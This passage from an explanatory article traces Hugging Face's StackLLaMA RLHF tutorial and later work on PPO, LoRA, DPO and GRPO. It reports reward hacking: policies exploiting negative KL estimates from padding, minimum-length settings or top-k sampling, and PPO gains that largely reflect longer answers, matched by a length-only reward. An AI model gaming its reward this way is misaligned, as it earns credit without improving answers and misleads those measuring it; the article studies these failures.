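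Now suppose the user has set a minimum length. The generation code blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough, so the policy always continues and the estimate is always −1.61. With β at 0.2, subtracting the scaled estimate from the reward gives a bonus of 0.32 per token, or 6.4 over 20 tokens. If the policy's probability of continuing fell to 0.01, the bonus would grow to 0.78 per token. The policy would be earning reward for predicting a token it can't generate, regardless of what the answer contains.

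A user's question on the company's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a passage of TRL documentation that lists two more routes to the same bonus:

- When a program generates several responses at once, it pads the finished ones until the last is done. Unless the trainer ignores the padding, the policy can learn to give it a very low probability.
- Top-k sampling chooses only among the k most likely tokens. A policy that spreads its probability thinly gives those tokens less than the reference model does, but the sampler picks them anyway.

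PPO optimizes for the bonus as it would for any other reward. The developers reported that it optimized toward the negative values and that training became unstable. According to Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, exploiting a bug of this kind is often much easier than learning the real reward. To fix it, the FAQ recommends plain sampling, with no minimum length and no restriction to the most likely tokens. It also recommends keeping the measured divergence between 0 and 10.

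The remaining problem was occasional spikes in the training loss, which could cause further instability. The developers had no explanation for the spikes. They listed them as an open issue and promised to add any fixes to TRL.

### What the run showed

The developers wrote of the PEFT library, "By using peft, anyone can run our example on a single GPU!" This is plausible in terms of memory. By their rule of thumb, training the policy takes about 8 to 10 GB, and the reward model takes another 7 GB in 8-bit, so both should fit on a 24 GB card.

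Time is the harder limit. The final PPO run took 20 hours on 24 A100s, or 480 GPU-hours, which would be 20 days on one card. The developers said eight A100s could give decent results in about 20 hours, but that is still nearly a week on one A100 and longer on a consumer card. These figures exclude supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and the failed attempts.

Under LLaMA's licence, the developers could not pass on Meta's weights, so they released only their adapters. Anyone who wanted to run StackLLaMA themselves had to apply to Meta for the base model, convert it to Hugging Face's format, and then add the adapters. The team also put a demo online for people who only wanted to try the model.

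The tutorial offers little evidence that reinforcement learning improved the answers. It includes the reward curve and one sample answer, which the developers called coherent while warning readers not to trust its advice yet. The curve shows that PPO raised the reward model's scores, but scores also rose in the runs whose answers filled up with code marks. The reward model also predicted people's preferences between WebGPT's answers no better than answer length did.

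A convincing test would have been to ask the model the same questions before and after PPO and have people choose which answers they preferred. Ziegler and colleagues had done this kind of comparison in 2019, and OpenAI did it for InstructGPT. Without it, readers can't tell how much of StackLLaMA's ability came from PPO and how much from supervised fine-tuning on Stack Exchange answers. The developers called the tutorial "just the first step" for anyone with a real use in mind, and told readers to rank the outputs of different versions of their model before going further.

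## What others found and built with the recipe

### Answers before and after PPO

In *A Long Way to Go* (October 2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues published a comparison of answers before and after PPO, which StackLLaMA's developers had not done. They used TRL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, starting from TRL's own fine-tuned Stack Exchange model, with 100,000 answer pairs. They trained rank-16 adapters on 8-bit models, using two 48 GB cards. The reward model took about six hours to train. 200 steps of PPO took 16 hours, or 32 GPU-hours, compared with 480 GPU-hours on faster cards for StackLLaMA's final run. Longer runs, of up to 400 steps, generally brought no further improvement.

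They then generated answers to 500 held-out questions and had a pool of OpenAI models choose between the old and new answer to each. The judges chose the PPO model's answers 58% of the time. But the average answer had also grown from 203 tokens to 257, about as long as the 256-token limit allowed.

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. About 53% of the gain remained on Stack Exchange questions, but only 2% on questions from the WebGPT dataset. The Stack Exchange figure may be higher partly because the answers there were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

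The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length/250 − 1 |

A 250-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 200-token answer gets 0.8, regardless of content. A further check used no training and kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model.

| Source of the answers | Average length in tokens | Win rate against the starting model |
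|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 257 | 58% |
| PPO with the length formula | 252 | 59% |
| Longest of eight, no PPO | 249 | 57% |

On this measure, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did no better than a token counter. The judges may favour long answers, which would inflate all three figures. In one published example of the extra length, someone asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. The starting model replied with a list of links. After PPO, the model wrote a confident numbered explanation that drew on Android.

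The most useful result came from changing the data. In the original pairs, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model. It was less accurate than the original, at 62% compared with 70%, but PPO with it produced answers of only 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. A bias towards length would have counted against these shorter answers, so this is better evidence of real improvement than the original 58%. A reward model's accuracy on held-out votes, the one figure StackLLaMA's developers reported for theirs, is therefore a poor guide to the final model's quality.

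Adding off-topic answers to the training pairs also helped, raising the reward model's accuracy to 73%. PPO with this reward model beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from off-topic answers in their ranking test.

### Repetition, and two alternatives to TRL's PPO

PPO can also make answers worse. In September 2023, Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft re-created the StackLLaMA experiment with 150,000 samples. Of the four datasets on which they tested ways to save memory, they found this one the hardest. Their ordinary PPO model, trained with LoRA, learned to repeat its answers, and repeated attempts did not fix this. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model as it was before PPO by 46.4% to 42.0%; the rest were ties. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, a model trained the same way beat the model it started from by 44.8% to 31.6%, so the problem was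 not LoRA or PPO in general.

Their own method, Hydra-PPO, takes TRL's weight sharing further. They train one model with two outputs, one that predicts the next token and one that scores the response. During PPO they attach two adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic. As in TRL, switching off the policy's adapter gives the reference model. Switching off the critic's gives the reward model, so all four models share one set of base weights. On an 80 GB A100 the models took 16 GB, compared with 53 GB for ordinary LoRA-PPO. The space saved allowed batches of four instead of one and cut the time per answer from 18.8 seconds to 6.5.

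Hydra-PPO's answers did not become repetitive, and GPT-4 preferred them to ordinary LoRA-PPO's by 51.8% to 36.8%. But Hydra-PPO beat the model it started from by only 45.6% to 45.2%, effectively a tie, so even the best of these runs shows no clear gain from PPO on Stack Exchange.

Santacroce and colleagues also tried a version with a single adapter for both the policy and the critic. It did badly on Stack Exchange, where GPT-4 preferred the plain fine-tuned model by 51.8% to 35.0%, but it beat plain fine-tuning on two of the other three datasets. They could only guess that sharing the adapter makes PPO less stable. TRL's value head sits on the policy and uses the same adapter, so some of StackLLaMA's instability may have come from this way of saving memory.

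In June 2023, researchers at UC Berkeley and Microsoft introduced APA, an algorithm meant to improve on PPO, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They compared the two algorithms on StackLLaMA's answer pairs. They trained on eight A100s with the same base model and adapter ranks as Hugging Face, but gave the value function its own network.

PPO pushes a token's probability up or down and relies on the clip to limit each step. APA instead sets a target for each token:

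log π_target = log ρ + Â/λ

Here ρ is the reference model's probability, Â is the token's advantage, and λ controls how far the policy can move from the reference model. Training reduces the squared difference between the policy's log probability and the target. With λ at 0.1, a token with an advantage of 0.1 gets a target about 2.7 times its reference probability. Because the target is calculated from the reference probability, the policy has a definite end point.

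The team tuned the methods to drift about equally far from the reference model. APA reached a higher reward than PPO and got there faster, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those from PPO and from supervised fine-tuning. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the policy's own best tokens, was unstable at every setting they tried. The PPO runs followed trlX's settings, so the comparison did not test TRL's code, and researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully. A better algorithm also does not fix the length problem, which comes from a flaw in the reward.

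### Does LoRA lower quality?

These experiments all used LoRA, so they can't show how its results compare with those of full training. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) made that comparison in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, using the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but a different task. They worked with AlpacaFarm, an open platform for training models to follow instructions, whose developers had released a model trained with full PPO on eight A100s. Sun and colleagues repeated the PPO stage with rank-8 adapters on two A100s in about ten hours.

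A pool of language models compared each version with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The fine-tuned starting model won 37.0% of the time, the full PPO model 46.7% and the LoRA model 47.5%. The last two scores are too close to show that LoRA is better, especially as the LoRA run was two and a half times as long. The comparison does show that LoRA can produce about the same gain with a quarter of the GPUs. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full PPO themselves.

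The adapter's settings mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full training. Sun and colleagues set α, which scales the adapter's effect, to 64. The win rate was about six points lower with α at 1, the default in the code they used.

They also found that dropping the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, which was 48.2% without it. They argue that LoRA limits drift by itself because it leaves most of the model frozen. Singhal and colleagues also used LoRA but got a different result. When they removed the penalty from their length-only runs, the win rate barely changed on Stack Exchange but fell from 64% to 51% on a dialogue dataset. The penalty seems necessary with a crude reward, even when using LoRA. Removing it would also save less memory in TRL than elsewhere, because TRL with LoRA keeps no second copy of the model.

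LoRA's one apparent advantage was accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked the models for biographies of 183 people and checked the individual claims. The starting model got 39.7% of its claims right, the LoRA model 39.4% and the full PPO model 34.5%. Both PPO models wrote longer biographies than the starting model, at 171 tokens for LoRA and 248 for full PPO. Length alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because a LoRA model trained without a KL penalty wrote 218 tokens per biography and still got 38.4% of its claims right.

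*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) reports that LoRA matches full training more broadly than expected. John Schulman, lead author on the original PPO paper, wrote it with colleagues at the company Thinking Machines. They note that training after pretraining uses fairly little data, so it seems wasteful to devote "a terabit of weights" to storing what a model learns from a gigabit or less. This applies especially to reinforcement learning, where a long response may yield only a single score.

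Hugging Face's *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a feature of TRL 1.14 for training on one machine while others generate the responses. The trainer has to keep sending those machines its latest weights, but with LoRA it sends only the adapter, which is a few megabytes at rank 1. LoRA, which made it possible to fit training on one card in 2023, therefore also makes it practical to spread training over machines without a fast connection between them.

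### From PPO to DPO and GRPO

While researchers were fixing problems with PPO, many users were switching to other methods. Rafailov and colleagues published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in May 2023, less than two months after StackLLaMA. In August, Hugging Face released a tutorial that used DPO to train Llama 2.

DPO follows from two formulas that StackLLaMA already relied on. Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives a response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

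r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives

loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(yⱼ|x) / ρ(yⱼ|x) ] − β · log [ π(yₖ|x) / ρ(yₖ|x) ] )

where yⱼ is the preferred answer and yₖ the other one. The policy's own probabilities now do the reward model's work. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before, while leaving the other unchanged. The difference becomes 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

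DPO removes most of what made StackLLaMA hard for someone with one graphics card. It needs no reward model or value head, and it generates no text during training, so it avoids the slow generation step and the bugs that produced negative KL estimates. It still needs a reference model, but with LoRA, the base model with the adapter turned off can serve as one.

DPO does not remove the bias in the votes. When Singhal and colleagues ran it on their Stack Exchange pairs, average length rose from 203 tokens to 248, almost as much as with PPO. When they used the policy's probabilities to predict which answer readers had preferred, the predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for the separate reward model.

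Reinforcement learning later became central to the field again, with a new source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right, so the reward need not come from a model of human preferences. TRL users usually train this way with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 reasoning model.

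GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward in place of the value head's prediction. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. These differences, usually rescaled, are the advantages. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

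TRL's PyPI page describes GRPO as more memory-efficient than PPO. The saving is largest when PPO uses a separate critic network, so it would have been small in TRL's 2023 version, where the value head shared the policy's weights.

TRL's priorities changed with the field. An earlier introduction to the library listed PPO among its main trainers and suggested that users "apply full RLHF using adapters". When Hugging Face released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026, it promised stability for a core set of methods and kept the rest in an experimental section, where features can change without notice. The announcement lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and the closely related RLOO as stable. PPO, the method TRL was originally built for, is not on the list. It is still available, but the library's documentation marks it as experimental.

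### Who used it

When Hugging Face released version 1.0, TRL had three million monthly downloads and 17,800 stars, the bookmarks that users leave on GitHub. By then, two popular fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, Unsloth and Axolotl, were built directly on TRL's trainers. The developers wrote that TRL "found out it already was" a library when changes to its code began breaking other people's software.

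These figures are a poor measure of how many people ran RLHF. They cover every method in the library, so they include people who only fine-tuned a model on example conversations as well as those who trained a reward model and ran PPO. Downloads also include automatic installations by other software. The rival library veRL had 20,200 stars, more than TRL, but only about 102,000 downloads a month, roughly a thirtieth of TRL's. Because the two projects are similarly popular, this gap suggests that other tools and automated systems account for many of TRL's downloads.

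There is much less direct evidence that hobbyists used PPO. The uploads from superzzp and Hagatiana and serp-ai's version of the merge script show that some outsiders used the code or adapted parts of it, but a handful of uploads doesn't show that many did. LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning program with 69,000 stars, offers PPO through TRL, so some people may have used TRL's PPO without working with the library directly, though how many is unknown.

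University researchers benefited most clearly. Singhal and colleagues, who worked at universities and at Salesforce, ran every experiment on two workstations, with two GPUs per run. This let them train many versions of the same model and find out what PPO was rewarding. Sun and colleagues also wanted to make RLHF accessible to "under-resourced labs", but chose AlpacaFarm over TRL because it came with a thorough evaluation, which TRL's demonstrations lacked.

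Small experiments are still cheap. One example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) trains agents to work together in about five hours on two H200 data-centre cards, for roughly $50. An amateur can afford that more easily than buying a 24 GB card.

The gap with the leading laboratories has still grown. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote StackLLaMA, said at Cornell in November 2026 that complete, frontier-level post-training was "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes. His slides for the talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), compare this to pretraining at the start of 2023. They cite estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.
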